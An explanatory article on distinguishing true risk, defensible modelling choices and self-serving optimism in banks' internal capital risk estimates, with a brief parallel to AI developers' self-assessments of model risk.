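# Telling legitimate method differences from optimism in the risk estimates of banks and AI developers

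## Risk estimates and the three explanations for a difference

A risk estimate is a figure or graded judgment that an organisation gives for the risk of its own loans, trading positions or AI models. Many large banks make these estimates under supervision, and the results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Companies that develop advanced AI make risk estimates when they judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm. In both fields, organisations that look alike report different estimates.

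Dispersion, the spread of estimates across organisations, has three possible sources. The organisations may face different risks. They may have made different modelling choices, all of which the rules allow and a competent analyst with no stake in the result could make. Or some may have produced estimates lower than the evidence supports, deliberately or through sincere optimism. Banks come first here because their supervisors have worked on separating these sources for more than a decade, with the help of written rules, yearly data and records of actual defaults.

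### Why some banks estimate their own risk

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the body of central banks and supervisors that writes international capital standards, set out the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach in *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001). It gave two reasons for relying on banks' own assessments: capital requirements would follow the drivers of loss in each bank's portfolio more closely, and banks would have a reason to keep improving their risk management. Banks had long sorted their borrowers into internal grades, so the information already existed. Under the alternative, a standardised approach, banks calculate their requirements from fixed parameters, according to the EU's 2024 amending regulation (EUR-Lex).

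The drawback of the IRB approach is that banks do part of the calculation and gain from a low result. In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Basel Committee wrote that banks have an incentive to minimise their capital, because less capital frees resources for profitable investment. Supervisors must approve each bank's use of the approach, and the Committee kept control of the formula.

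European banks still rely heavily on the IRB approach. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates bank supervision, reports that IRB estimates cover a little under half of performing exposures, and 57.6% at the largest institutions (EBA 2026, using data up to June 2025).

### From an estimate to a capital requirement

Four inputs describe a loan. The probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that the borrower defaults within one year. In practice, a bank estimates it for a whole rating grade, as the average share of borrowers in that grade who default in a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the estimated share of the exposure that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, after selling collateral and recovering what it can. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower will owe when they default, including likely further drawings on open credit lines.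 Maturity (M) is the remaining life of the loan in years. Multiplying PD, LGD and EAD gives the expected loss, which banks treat as a cost of business and cover through pricing and provisions.

All IRB banks estimate PD. Banks on the "advanced" version also estimate LGD and EAD, while those on the "foundation" version use an LGD set by the rules. For example, South Africa's rules, as reproduced by Acts Online, set the LGD at 45% for senior unsecured claims on financial institutions and 40% for those on other companies.

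Capital is there for the losses above the expected level. For a loan to a large company, the formula for the capital requirement K, as a share of the exposure, is:

K = [LGD × N( G(PD) / √(1 − R) + √(R / (1 − R)) × G(0.999) ) − PD × LGD] × [1 + (M − 2.5) × b] / (1 − 1.5 × b)

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), with w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R is the asset correlation, which measures how closely the borrower's finances follow the economy. It falls from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest, with a further reduction for firms with annual sales below €50 million.

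The formula is based on a model by the economist Robert Merton, in which a borrower defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. If asset values follow a normal distribution, G(PD) converts the default probability into the threshold below which the borrower defaults. The formula then calculates the default rate in a year so bad for the whole economy that only one year in a thousand would be worse. Multiplying that rate by LGD gives the loss in the bad year, and subtracting PD × LGD removes the expected loss. The last factor raises the requirement for longer loans, which have more time to deteriorate.

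Risk-weighted assets (RWA) equal 12.5 × K × EAD, where 12.5 is the reciprocal of the 8% minimum capital ratio. The risk weight is 12.5 × K, so a loan with a risk weight of 100% needs capital equal to 8% of its value.

Suppose two banks each lend €100 million for 2.5 years to a large company, and both put LGD at 45%. Bank 1 estimates a PD of 1.0% and Bank 2 estimates 0.5%.

| Step | Bank 1 (PD 1.0%) | Bank 2 (PD 0.5%) |
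|---|---|---|
| Asset correlation R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the bad year | 14.03% | 9.77% |
| Bad-year loss minus expected loss | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity factor | 1.260 | 1.334 |
| Capital requirement K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight | 92.32% | 69.61% |
| Capital on €100 million | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |

Both risk weights match the published table for this formula, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), to two decimal places. The Basel Committee's newer table, in *CRE99 Application guidance*, uses an LGD of 40% for companies and lists 82.06% and 61.88%. Multiplying these by 45/40 gives the same figures as the 2019 table.

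Halving the PD halves the expected loss, from €450,000 to €225,000 a year, but it lowers the capital requirement by only a quarter, or €1.82 million, partly because the formula assigns safer borrowers a higher correlation and a larger maturity factor. Lowering the LGD reduces capital by the same proportion, because K is proportional to LGD. Bank 2 could have kept its PD at 1.0% and reached the same capital figure by lowering its LGD from 45% to about 34%. An advanced bank also has more room for judgment in estimating LGD than PD. The formula converts an average PD into a bad-year PD, but the Basel Committee decided that practice in LGD estimation was still changing too much for a single conversion rule, and asked banks to estimate their own LGD for a downturn.

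A gap of this size is common. Among EU banks on the advanced approach, the EBA found that the PD for large companies was 0.59% at the lower quartile and 1.23% at the upper quartile. At the tenth and ninetieth percentiles it was 0.38% and 2.42%, a ratio of more than six to one. Each bank's PD covers its own borrowers, so these figures alone are not enough to identify the cause of the gap.

The Basel Committee required that the capital for a loan depend only on that loan and not on the rest of the portfolio. If two banks hold an identical loan and have different capital requirements under the same rules, the difference must therefore come from the inputs. The Committee chose a standard as severe as a one-in-a-thousand year partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates. This margin makes the system as a whole more tolerant of mistakes, but the same formula applies to every bank, so it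 doesn't help distinguish a bank that has made an error from one that has deliberately understated its risk. The floor under PD, which the Committee now sets at 0.05% for loans to companies and banks, doesn't help either, because it rules out only the very lowest estimates.

### The three explanations in one equation

Bank 2's PD is half of Bank 1's. Perhaps its borrower really is sounder. Perhaps it calibrated its model on a longer run of years, or added a smaller margin of conservatism, the amount a bank adds to an estimate to cover known weaknesses in its data or method. Or perhaps it has simply been too generous to itself. A small statistical model makes it easier to see what evidence could tell these apart:

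log eᵢⱼ = tⱼ + mᵢ + λᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here eᵢⱼ is analyst i's estimate for case j, and tⱼ is the true risk of that case, both on a log scale. An analyst may be a bank, a team or a company. The method effect mᵢ is the shift from analyst i's defensible modelling choices. Leniency λᵢ is zero for an analyst who follows the evidence and negative for one whose estimates are lower than the evidence supports. The noise εᵢⱼ varies from case to case without a pattern. Logarithms are convenient because people tend to compare risks by ratio. An analyst who halves every PD shifts every log estimate by −0.69, whether the PD was 4% or 0.4%.

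If Bank 1 rates its own borrower (case 1) and Bank 2 rates a different one (case 2), the gap between their log estimates is

(t₁ − t₂) + (m₁ − m₂) + (λ₁ − λ₂) + noise.

Nobody can work out the difference in true risk from this sum alone, because the sum also includes other terms. A gap of 0.69 might come entirely from true risk or not from true risk at all.

If both banks rate the same borrower, t is the same on both sides and drops out:

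(m₁ − m₂) + (λ₁ − λ₂) + noise.

This helps, and with many shared borrowers the noise averages out too. But the remaining gap combines the difference in method with any difference in leniency, and more shared cases can't separate the two. Suppose the average gap settles at 0.69. Bank 2 could be honest and use a method that gives estimates 0.69 lower. The methods could be equivalent, with the whole 0.69 due to leniency. Or Bank 2's method could be more cautious by 0.20, with leniency of 0.89. All three would produce the same data. Leniency that every bank shares is an even harder problem, because it cancels out of any comparison between them.

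With records of actual defaults over enough years and borrowers, a supervisor can estimate tⱼ, and then m + λ for each bank separately rather than only the gap between two banks. This can establish that a bank's figures were too low, but not why.

Requiring everyone to use one method would not separate legitimate method differences from leniency, because leniency mostly works through method. A bank that wants a low figure, or is inclined to believe one, reaches it through its choices about data, definitions and adjustments. Removing those choices reduces both method differences and leniency, and there is no way to tell how much of the reduction came from each.

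What would separate them is something that shifts leniency and leaves method alone. The obvious candidate is the strength of the incentive. Suppose the same bank rates the same borrower with the same permitted method on two occasions, and a low figure is worth much more to it on one of them. True risk and method effect both cancel, and the change in the log estimate is

λᵢ(strong incentive) − λᵢ(weak incentive) + noise.

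The inference depends on nothing else having changed. A bank short of capital may also change whom it lends to, or bring forward a model revision it had already planned, in which case t or m has changed too. The comparison also detects only leniency that responds to the incentive, so sincere optimism that stays constant regardless of the stakes will look just like a method effect.

The equation also simplifies by giving each analyst one constant shift for all cases. A bank might be lenient only on its largest loans, or use a method that works in its home market but not elsewhere. Comparing estimates on shared cases can reveal such patterns, though they will also need an explanation.

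### The legal test in Article 78

After the financial crisis, European legislators faced a version of this problem when banks' capital ratios turned out to rest on very different probabilities of default, losses given default and modelling methods. The EBA (2014) wrote in a consultation paper on benchmarking that such differences may well come from differences in underlying risk. In later draft standards, it added that a substantial divergence may signal a need to analyse the methods further (EBA, 2015). The concern extended beyond Europe, and the Basel Committee published its own analysis of differences in risk-weighted assets in *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013).

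Article 78 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, adopted in 2013, requires banks that use approved internal models to calculate capital requirements to run those models on common benchmark portfolios at least once a year and explain their methods. Supervisors must assess the quality of those methods, paying particular attention to significant differences in results for the same exposure, unusually high or low diversity of approach, and systematic underestimation.

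Paragraph 4 requires supervisors to investigate the reasons when a bank diverges significantly from most of its peers, or when banks' approaches have so little in common that results vary widely. Supervisors must take corrective action "if it can be clearly identified" that the bank's approach makes its capital requirement too low and that the shortfall is "not attributable to differences in the underlying risks" of its loans or trading positions.

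In the equation's terms, this wording separates t from the sum of m and λ. It doesn't mention motive, so it covers an honest bank whose method produces too low a figure as well as a self-serving one. Divergence from peers only triggers an investigation, and a bank's figure can be well below those of its peers without being an underestimate. The duty to correct in paragraph 4 applies only when a bank's requirement comes out too low.

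Supervisors need to separate method from leniency because of paragraph 5, although paragraph 4 alone might suggest otherwise. Under paragraph 5, corrective action must preserve the objectives of an internal approach, and so it must not "lead to standardisation or preferred methods", create wrong incentives or cause herd behaviour. A supervisor who pushed every low estimate up to the peer median would breach that principle. To correct an underestimate while still allowing legitimate variety, the supervisor has to judge which choices were defensible, which again means separating m from λ. The words "clearly identified" put the burden of proof on the supervisor.

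### The same question for AI developers

An AI developer that assesses its own model is in a similar position to an IRB bank. It knows the model better than outsiders do, and it may gain from a low risk estimate, since a high one can delay a release or require costly safeguards. When two developers reach different judgments, their models may have different capabilities. The developers may have used different but reasonable tests for uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's ability to do a harmful task. Or one of them may be too optimistic.

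The equation also applies to AI developers, with developers as the analysts and their models as the cases, although many of their judgments are grades that would need a numerical scale before anyone could subtract them. Developers have less evidence to use with the equation than banks do. Each developer mostly assesses its own models, so few models are assessed by more than one developer, and there is no long record of the severe harms at issue, as there is of defaults at a bank.

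## Removing differences in true risk

One bank may hold mostly mortgages and another mostly loans to companies, so their average capital requirements would differ even if they agreed on how risky every borrower was. Supervisors try to remove such differences with a top-down decomposition, which works from the totals that banks already report rather than from individual loans. The aim is to remove differences in true risk (t in the previous section's equation) so that only method, leniency and noise remain.

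### Equalising the banks' portfolios

The EBA's starting point is the global charge, which adds expected loss (EL) to risk-weighted assets and divides by exposure:

GC = (RWA + 12.5 × EL) / EAD

The EBA (2013) explains this choice with two banks that each have an exposure of 100 and RWA of 40. The first expects to lose 1 and the second 3. The ratio of RWA to exposure is 40% for both, but the global charge is 52.5% for the first and 77.5% for the second.

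A bank's global charge is the average of the charges on its portfolios, weighted by size:

GCᵢ = Σₚ qᵢₚ × cᵢₚ

Here qᵢₚ is the share of bank i's exposure that sits in portfolio p, and cᵢₚ is the charge on that portfolio. The decomposition then has four steps:

1. Calculate the global charge of every bank, take the standard deviation across banks, and set it to 100.
2. Give every bank the average bank's portfolio shares, but keep its own charge on each portfolio. Recalculate the standard deviation.
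3. Within each portfolio, give every bank the average bank's share of defaulted loans, and recalculate again.
4. Read what is left. If the standard deviation is now 42, the controls explain 58% of the dispersion and the residual is 42.

Defaulted loans get their own step because they raise the charge so much. Their PD is 100%, so their expected loss equals the full LGD. With an LGD of 40%, expected loss alone adds 12.5 × 40%, or 500% of the loan, to the charge. The average global charge in the EBA's 2011 data was about 50%, so one extra percentage point of defaulted loans can raise a portfolio's charge by four or five percentage points.

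The answer depends on the order of the steps. Another of the EBA's examples has two banks with nearly the same charges but opposite portfolios:

| | Company loans: share, charge | Retail loans: share, charge | Global charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 10%, 30% | 90%, 42% | 40.8% |
| Bank B | 90%, 30% | 10%, 40% | 31.0% |

Bank B has a different mix of loans from Bank A and a lower retail charge. If we change Bank A's mix first, its global charge falls from 40.8% to 31.2%, so mix explains 9.6 points of the 9.8-point difference between the banks. If we change the retail charge first, the global charge falls to 39.0%, which leaves 8.0 points for mix. The share explained by mix is therefore 98% or 82%, depending on the order. The EBA's illustrative split, 9 points for mix and 0.8 for charges, lies between these two results.

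One remedy is to try every order and average the results, which is called Shapley decomposition. In this example, it attributes 8.8 points to mix and 1.0 to charges. Bruno, Corielli and colleagues (2026), in *The Informational Content of Bank Risk Weights*, used it to choose controls for a study of 43 European banks. Bank size, the share of loans in total assets and the share of liquid assets together accounted for more than 70% of what their model explained. Averaging keeps the result from depending on an arbitrary order, but it doesn't establish that a control measures true risk.

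### Results from 2013 to 2023

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) used supervisory data from more than 100 major banks. It attributed "most" of the variation in average risk weights to the composition of banks' assets, though the published summary gives no percentage. It also found material variation from the practices of banks and supervisors.

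A few months earlier, the EBA had published figures for each step, using end-2011 data from 89 banks in 16 countries. It measured dispersion as the gap, in percentage points, between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the global charge, rather than as a standard deviation. It also added two controls for exposures that IRB banks keep under the standardised approach.

| After equalising | Gap between 5th and 95th percentiles | Banks with a charge of 35–65% |
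|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.0 | 45% |
| Share of exposure under the standardised approach | 75.4 | 49% |
| Average risk weight of that exposure | 61.8 | 56% |
| Mix of IRB portfolios | 46.9 | 74% |
| Share of defaulted IRB loans | 29.1 | 90% |

The four controls together cut the gap by 58%, and by 48% among the 20 largest banks. The first control widened the gap, which can happen when one difference between banks offsets another.

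Later exercises used the standard deviation. The EBA's *Draft Skeleton Chart Pack for the 2023 Benchmarking* gives the figures below, again in percentage points of the global charge. Low-default portfolios are loans to governments, banks and large companies, together with specialised lending such as project finance. High-default portfolios are mortgages, other retail loans and loans to smaller companies.

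| Portfolios | Standard deviation, 2022 exercise | Explained share, 2022 | Standard deviation, 2023 exercise | Banks, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 58% | 17 | 80 |
| Low-default | 29 | 56% | 35 | 85 |
| High-default | 24 | 71% | 22 | 94 |

A note to the 2023 charts puts the overall explained share at 52% for the 89 banks that took part in both years. But the formula printed beside it gives 47%, so we can't tell from these figures whether the share has fallen since 2022. The 2022 share of 58% also doesn't confirm the 58% found in 2013, because the two calculations used different measures of dispersion and different controls.

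Indexing the start at 100 also hides the initial amount of dispersion. In 2022 the unexplained dispersion was about 13 points for low-default portfolios (44% of 29) and 7 points for high-default ones (29% of 24). The low-default figure is nearly twice the other, a wider difference than a reader might infer from the explained shares of 56% and 71%.

Part of the explained share may reflect how the EBA fills gaps in the data rather than measured differences in risk. When a bank has no charge for a portfolio, the EBA uses the benchmark value. A bank without mortgages is therefore treated as having the average bank's share of mortgages at the average bank's charge, which brings it closer to its peers and reduces dispersion.

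### What the residual contains

The residual contains every defensible difference in method and can also contain differences in true risk, so it should not be read as the amount of leniency in the system. The EBA warned against a reading of this kind in 2013, because two banks' corporate loans can share a label but differ in risk. One bank may accept weaker borrowers, or ask for less collateral.

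Removing differences in true risk can also hide leniency. A control removes whatever varies with it, and some controls, such as the share of defaulted loans, depend on the bank's own judgment. A bank that is slow to classify loans as defaulted reports a smaller share and has a lower global charge. Equalising the share across banks removes that difference in the charge and counts it as explained. In the 2013 study, this step accounted for 17.8 of the 40.9 points that the EBA removed. The EBA acknowledged that banks' treatment of defaulted assets, and their choice of which exposures to leave under the standardised approach, may reflect differing practices that need further investigation.

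Leniency can reduce dispersion. Suppose two banks should have charges of 40% and 60%, and the riskier bank lowers its figure to 45%. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 5. A supervisor who looked only at dispersion would think the banks had become more consistent.

For these reasons, the residual is neither an upper nor a lower limit on leniency. It is useful for deciding what to examine next. In 2013 it was concentrated in corporate and retail loans, and the EBA expected to examine those portfolios more closely.

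### Comparing estimates with realised defaults

Portfolio labels are a rough measure of risk. For PD, a supervisor can do better by comparing each bank's estimate with its borrowers' actual defaults. In the EBA's 2024 exercise, five-year average default rates explained between 15% and 42% of the variance in PD across banks, depending on the asset class.

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so these percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones. A control that cuts the standard deviation from 100 to 42 cuts the variance by 82%, because 0.42² is about 0.18. Explaining 42% of the variance lowers the standard deviation by 24%, and explaining 15% lowers it by 8%. The two kinds of study also have different purposes. Top-down decomposition measures how much banks differ because they hold different portfolios, while the default-rate test is used to find the cause of differences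 within one asset class, where agreement should be easier.

For its 2025 exercise, the EBA sorted banks into four groups by their ten-year average default rate and looked at the PDs in each group. This splits the variance in two:

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

If PDs followed default rates closely, most of the variance would lie between groups. Suppose four equally large groups have average PDs of 1.0%, 1.4%, 1.8% and 2.6%, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.8 points. The variance is then 0.35 between groups and 0.64 within them. Average PD rises from group to group, but the grouping explains only 35% of the variance, and many banks in the safest group have higher PDs than some banks in the riskiest.

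The EBA found such a pattern. Average PD rose with the default rate, but the groups overlapped widely. For corporate loans, the two groups with the lowest default rates differed little, and for small-business retail loans, the two middle groups were hard to tell apart. Credit cards and other revolving loans showed the clearest separation, but even there the top two groups overlapped. The EBA concluded that default rates alone do not appear to justify the dispersion. It listed possible causes for later study: the length of the data series, differences in how banks set margins of conservatism, and different approaches to calibration.

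A past default rate is an imperfect measure of true risk because it partly reflects luck and describes the borrowers a bank used to have, who may not resemble its current ones. Both problems lower the explained share even if every bank is honest. Definitions of default were also less uniform before the EBA's common rules began to apply in January 2021, and most of a ten-year average ending in 2024 comes from those earlier years. However, a bank that recognises defaults late will have both a low default rate and a low PD, so comparing the two will not expose the leniency.

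On average, PDs were higher than ten-year default rates in every asset class, which is evidence against general understatement. But particular banks could still have understated their PDs.

Differences in LGD are harder to explain. Collateral is the obvious driver, and the EBA measured it by loan-to-value, the ratio of a bank's total exposures to the total value of the collateral behind them. This ratio depends on lending policy rather than modelling, so it should reflect true risk. For corporate loans, it explained about 15% of the variance in LGD, and LGDs still ranged from around 10% to 40% among banks with a ratio below 2.5. The relationship was even weaker for mortgages. But a single ratio for a whole bank is crude because it omits the type of collateral and how quickly courts let a lender sell it. The EBA's work on national insolvency rules suggests that legal systems affect recoveries.

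Dispersion has narrowed for PD but not clearly for LGD. For corporate loans, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of PD fell from about 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025, while the spread among the middle half of banks stayed about the same. The EBA suggests that regulation may have made estimation more uniform. If so, some of the fall reflects fewer differences in method, and it is unclear how much leniency was also removed.

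### Market prices as an outside measure

Default rates come from the bank's own records. Share prices offer a measure of risk that the bank doesn't calculate. Bastos e Santos, Esho and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in risk-weighted assets*, used them to construct a variability ratio:

variability ratio = market-implied average risk weight / reported average risk weight

To get the numerator, they started with the probability that the bank itself will default within a year, which the rating company Moody's estimates using the bank's share price and debts. They put this probability into the IRB formula as if the bank were a borrower, with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. A heavily indebted bank can be likely to default even if its assets are safe, so they used a regression to adjust every bank to the average level of debt. The denominator is the bank's reported RWA divided by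 its total assets.

Across 76 large banks in 21 countries between 2001 and 2016, the median ratio was about 2 in most years. This doesn't mean that banks understated their risk by half, because the level depends on assumptions such as the LGD. Using an LGD of 40% instead of 45% would reduce a ratio of 2.0 to about 1.8. Market opinion also changes much faster than reported risk weights. The median was lowest in 2006 and 2007, just before the financial crisis, when investors saw little risk in banks. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing banks in the same year than for judging the banking system as a whole.

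Such a comparison can test whether banks with little capital to spare report lower risk than the market sees. Bastos e Santos and colleagues ranked banks by their 2006 Tier 1 ratio, which is core capital divided by RWA, and compared the lowest quarter with the highest. From 2013, the lowest quarter had higher variability ratios than the highest, by 0.47 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2016. They interpreted this as evidence that capital-constrained banks had gamed their models.

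When the regression allows each country its own average, the difference falls to 0.01 in 2014 and 0.14 in 2016, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The study notes that the constrained banks may have been concentrated in certain countries. Countries may differ in accounting, law or economic conditions, in which case the original result was a false alarm. Or supervisors in some countries may have tolerated lenient models, in which case the country control removes the effect the study was looking for. The regression alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Country controls can also remove most of the variation between banks. In Bruno and colleagues' European sample, country alone accounts for 77% of the variation in average risk weights, and some countries have only one bank.

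A high ratio also has explanations other than gaming. Over the full period, banks with more derivatives had higher ratios, by about 0.5 for every extra ten percentage points of total assets held in derivatives. Investors may demand a premium for assets they can't easily inspect, even when the bank has valued them honestly.

Bruno and colleagues instead examined whether banks with riskier assets also report higher risk weights. They measured risk by asset volatility, which is how much the value of a bank's assets fluctuates, as implied by its share price. In 298 annual observations from 2008 to 2014, they found no significant relationship for the average bank, but a positive one for banks using internal models. Among those banks, a rise of one standard deviation in asset volatility was associated with an average risk weight almost five percentage points higher. The relationship was strongest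 where banks used the advanced approach for more of their corporate loans.

It also held for banks with little capital (Tier 1 ratios below 7% or 8% in 2008). This is evidence against scarce capital making internal estimates worthless, but weaker evidence against leniency. If a bank lowered all its risk weights by the same number of points, riskier banks would still report higher figures than safer ones and the slope would not change. A proportional cut would flatten the slope, but the lowest tenth of the 43 banks is only about four banks, too few to reveal a modest change. In the same study, banks with internal models had average risk weights about 16 percentage points lower than other banks at typical levels of volatility. The gap could reflect more precise measurement, different lending or leniency.

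Studies of this kind disagree partly because they use different controls. Korsgaard (2019), in *Risk and Risk Weights*, argues that many earlier studies included "bad controls", such as profitability and sources of funding. These variables are not in the risk-weight formula, but they tend to vary with the riskiness of a bank's assets. Controlling for them removes part of the real link between risk and risk weights, so the weights look less informative than they are.

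Korsgaard found that risk weights explained about half of the variation in the credit losses that 48 banks projected in the EBA's 2018 stress test, which estimates losses in a severe recession. But the banks made those projections themselves, often with the same models they used for their risk weights or similar ones. As Korsgaard points out, a mistake in the model could affect both figures. Comparing the two could therefore miss a bank that is lenient in both.

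### How many defaults a test needs

Realised defaults are still the most direct evidence about a PD, but they are useful only when there are enough of them. Suppose a bank reports a PD of 0.5% on 1,000 loans that default independently. The supervisor should expect 5 defaults in a year if that PD is right, and 10 if the true PD is 1.0%.

A test at the 5% level rejects the bank's figure only if the number of defaults is so high that an accurate bank would reach it at most 5% of the time. The threshold here is 10 defaults, because an accurate bank would have at least 10 about 3% of the time and at least 9 about 7% of the time. If the true PD is 1.0%, the bank has 10 or more defaults in about 54% of years, so almost half the time the test fails to detect that the bank has reported half its true PD. The chance of detection, called the power of the test, rises to about 84% with 2,000 loans.

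A low-default portfolio might have 200 loans, a reported PD of 0.05% and a true PD of 0.10%. The bank is again reporting half the true risk, but the expected number of defaults is 0.1 under the reported PD and 0.2 under the true one.

| | 1,000 loans | 200 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Reported PD, true PD | 0.5%, 1.0% | 0.05%, 0.10% |
| Expected defaults if the report is right | 5 | 0.1 |
| Expected defaults at the true PD | 10 | 0.2 |
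| Defaults needed to reject | 10 | 2 |
| Chance of detecting the error | 54% | 1.7% |

A single default isn't enough to reject the report, since an accurate bank would have at least one about 10% of the time. The supervisor needs at least two in the same year, which happens in fewer than 2% of years at the true PD. To match the power of the larger portfolio, the supervisor would need about 10,000 loans, or 50 years of records for these 200. The borrowers, the model and probably the bank would change over those 50 years.

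Loans do not default independently, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once. With the asset correlations in the Basel formula, a bank with an accurate PD of 0.5% would see about 20 defaults per 1,000 loans in the worst year out of twenty. The threshold therefore has to rise from 10 defaults to about 20, and the chance of detecting a true PD of 1.0% in a single year falls to roughly 13%. More loans from the same year hardly help, since they all share the same economy, so the supervisor needs data from more years, preferably including a recession.

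Failure to reject a low PD is therefore weak evidence that it is correct, especially in low-default portfolios, which also had the greatest dispersion in the EBA's 2023 exercise. For these portfolios, supervisors can ask several banks to rate the same borrowers instead of waiting for defaults.

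## Giving every analyst the same case

In a hypothetical portfolio exercise, a supervisor asks every bank to estimate the risk of the same borrowers or trading positions. The borrowers are usually real, but the loans may be invented so that every bank rates a claim on the same terms. Differences between the banks' estimates therefore can't come from differences in true risk.

### Agreement about ranking, disagreement about level

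For its 2013 study of credit risk, the Basel Committee asked 32 large international banks for their estimates on governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed about how risky each borrower was, in both probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD).

Agreement on ranking is useful to a bank deciding whom to lend to, but capital requirements depend on the size of the estimated default probabilities, and a bank can halve all of them without changing its ranking.

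The Committee used a capital ratio (capital divided by RWA) of 10% to illustrate how the differences could affect capital. Individual practice could move the reported ratio of some outlying banks by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, though most banks were closer to the benchmark. If typical estimates would give a ratio of 10%, a bank that reports 12% has RWA about 17% lower than those estimates would produce, and a bank that reports 8% has RWA 25% higher.

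Banks' figures were closest together for companies and furthest apart for governments. This is surprising because the EBA's top-down study of the same year found that the unexplained dispersion was concentrated in corporate and retail loans. One explanation is that much of the unexplained dispersion in corporate loans reflected real differences in risk, since banks lend to different companies and that difference disappears when they all rate the same ones. But the borrowers that banks share are mainly large, well-known firms, and banks may disagree more about smaller ones.

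The EBA (2013) ran a similar exercise with 35 banks from 13 EU countries. It told them to assume that every loan was senior and unsecured, so that differences in collateral would not affect the answers. Some banks had low risk weights for one or two of the three types of borrower (governments, banks and large companies), but few had low risk weights for all three. This is evidence against the idea that a few banks understate risk for every type of borrower, though a bank could still be lenient only where it has the most to gain.

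Most banks put LGD close to 45%, the figure the rules then set for banks on the foundation approach. A few advanced banks had models that distinguished more finely between borrowers, and their LGDs ranged from almost zero to 100%. Interviews with 12 of the banks revealed many ordinary reasons for differences in PD. The banks used rating scales with different numbers of grades, matched those grades to agency ratings in different ways, and updated their ratings at different intervals. They also relied more on expert judgment than they did elsewhere, because they had so few defaults to learn from.

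### Replacing one input at a time

A low risk weight on a shared borrower could come from any of the inputs to the formula. To find out which, the EBA substitutes benchmark values for the bank's PD, LGD and maturity and records how the risk weight changes.

Suppose a bank gives a large company a PD of 0.5% and an LGD of 45%, on a loan with 1.5 years to run. The benchmark values are 1.0%, 40% and 2.5 years.

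| Inputs used | PD | LGD | Maturity | Risk weight | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own | 0.5% | 45% | 1.5 years | 58.0% | |
| Benchmark PD | 1.0% | 45% | 1.5 years | 79.6% | +21.6 |
| Benchmark PD and LGD | 1.0% | 40% | 1.5 years | 70.8% | −8.8 |
| All benchmark values | 1.0% | 40% | 2.5 years | 82.1% | +11.3 |

The bank's risk weight is 24.1 points below the benchmark. Its low PD lowers the risk weight by 21.6 points and its shorter loan by 11.3, while its high LGD raises it by 8.8. The supervisor should ask about the PD, because a shorter loan carries less risk and the LGD is more cautious than the benchmark. As with portfolio mix in the top-down method, the size of each effect depends on the order in which the supervisor replaces the inputs. If the supervisor replaced the LGD first, its effect would be 6.4 points instead of 8.8.

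In its 2023 exercise, the EBA reported how far banks' risk weights deviated from the benchmark on common borrowers. The table gives the interquartile range (the gap between the lower and upper quartiles) of these deviations for banks on the advanced approach. "Institutions" are mainly other banks.

| Borrowers | All inputs | PD | LGD | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 10% | 8% | 5% | 6% |
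| Governments | 9% | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| Institutions | 7% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

PD was the largest source of dispersion for large companies, and LGD was the largest for governments. A year earlier, the overall ranges were 9%, 8% and 11%. The EBA did not adjust for changes in the sample of banks and borrowers, so the fall for institutions may not reflect any change in practice.

For institutions, the median advanced bank was 7.6% below the benchmark. The median effect of PD was +0.6% and that of LGD was zero, while maturity contributed −8.2%. Without this breakdown, a supervisor might suspect that banks were lenient towards each other, when the main cause was the maturity of the loans. But maturity also depends partly on method. In 2013 the EBA found that banks and supervisors calculated it in different ways, which could materially affect risk weights.

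The 2013 exercise had also suggested that banks with low PDs tended to have high LGDs, so that the two partly offset each other. The 2023 ranges show little sign of this. If the effects of PD, LGD and maturity were independent, the combined range would be roughly the square root of the sum of their squared ranges, which is 11% for large companies, 8% for governments and 6% for institutions. The actual figures are 10%, 9% and 7%.

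### Banks that are consistently high or low

A supervisor looking for method effects or leniency needs to distinguish consistent differences between banks from noise on individual borrowers. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) used syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower, to separate the two. Each bank earns or loses in proportion to its share, so the banks' holdings differ only in size.

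The data came from a Federal Reserve survey of nine large US banks in May 2011. It included 659 loans that at least two of the banks had rated, mostly to large public companies, and 1,795 estimates of each parameter. With i for the bank and j for the loan, the regression was:

estimateᵢⱼ = γⱼ + δᵢ + βXᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The loan effect γⱼ captures everything about the loan that is the same for all the banks, including its true risk. The bank effect δᵢ is the average difference between bank i's estimates and the median bank's, so it combines method and leniency. Xᵢⱼ records whether the bank led the syndicate and whether it had dealt with the borrower before, and εᵢⱼ is noise.

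| | PD | LGD |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 0.36% | 40.7% |
| Typical (median) gap between two banks on the same loan | 0.17 points | 13 points |
| Banks that differ significantly from the median bank | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Lowest and highest bank effects among these | −0.62 and +0.45 points | −12.79 and +17.44 points |

For PD, most of the disagreement was noise. Two banks often gave the same borrower different figures, but few banks were consistently low or high. For LGD, nearly every bank had its own consistent level. If the median bank put the LGD of a loan at 40.7%, the lowest bank would put it at 27.9% and the highest at 58.1%. Capital is proportional to LGD, so the highest bank would need about twice as much capital as the lowest for the same loans.

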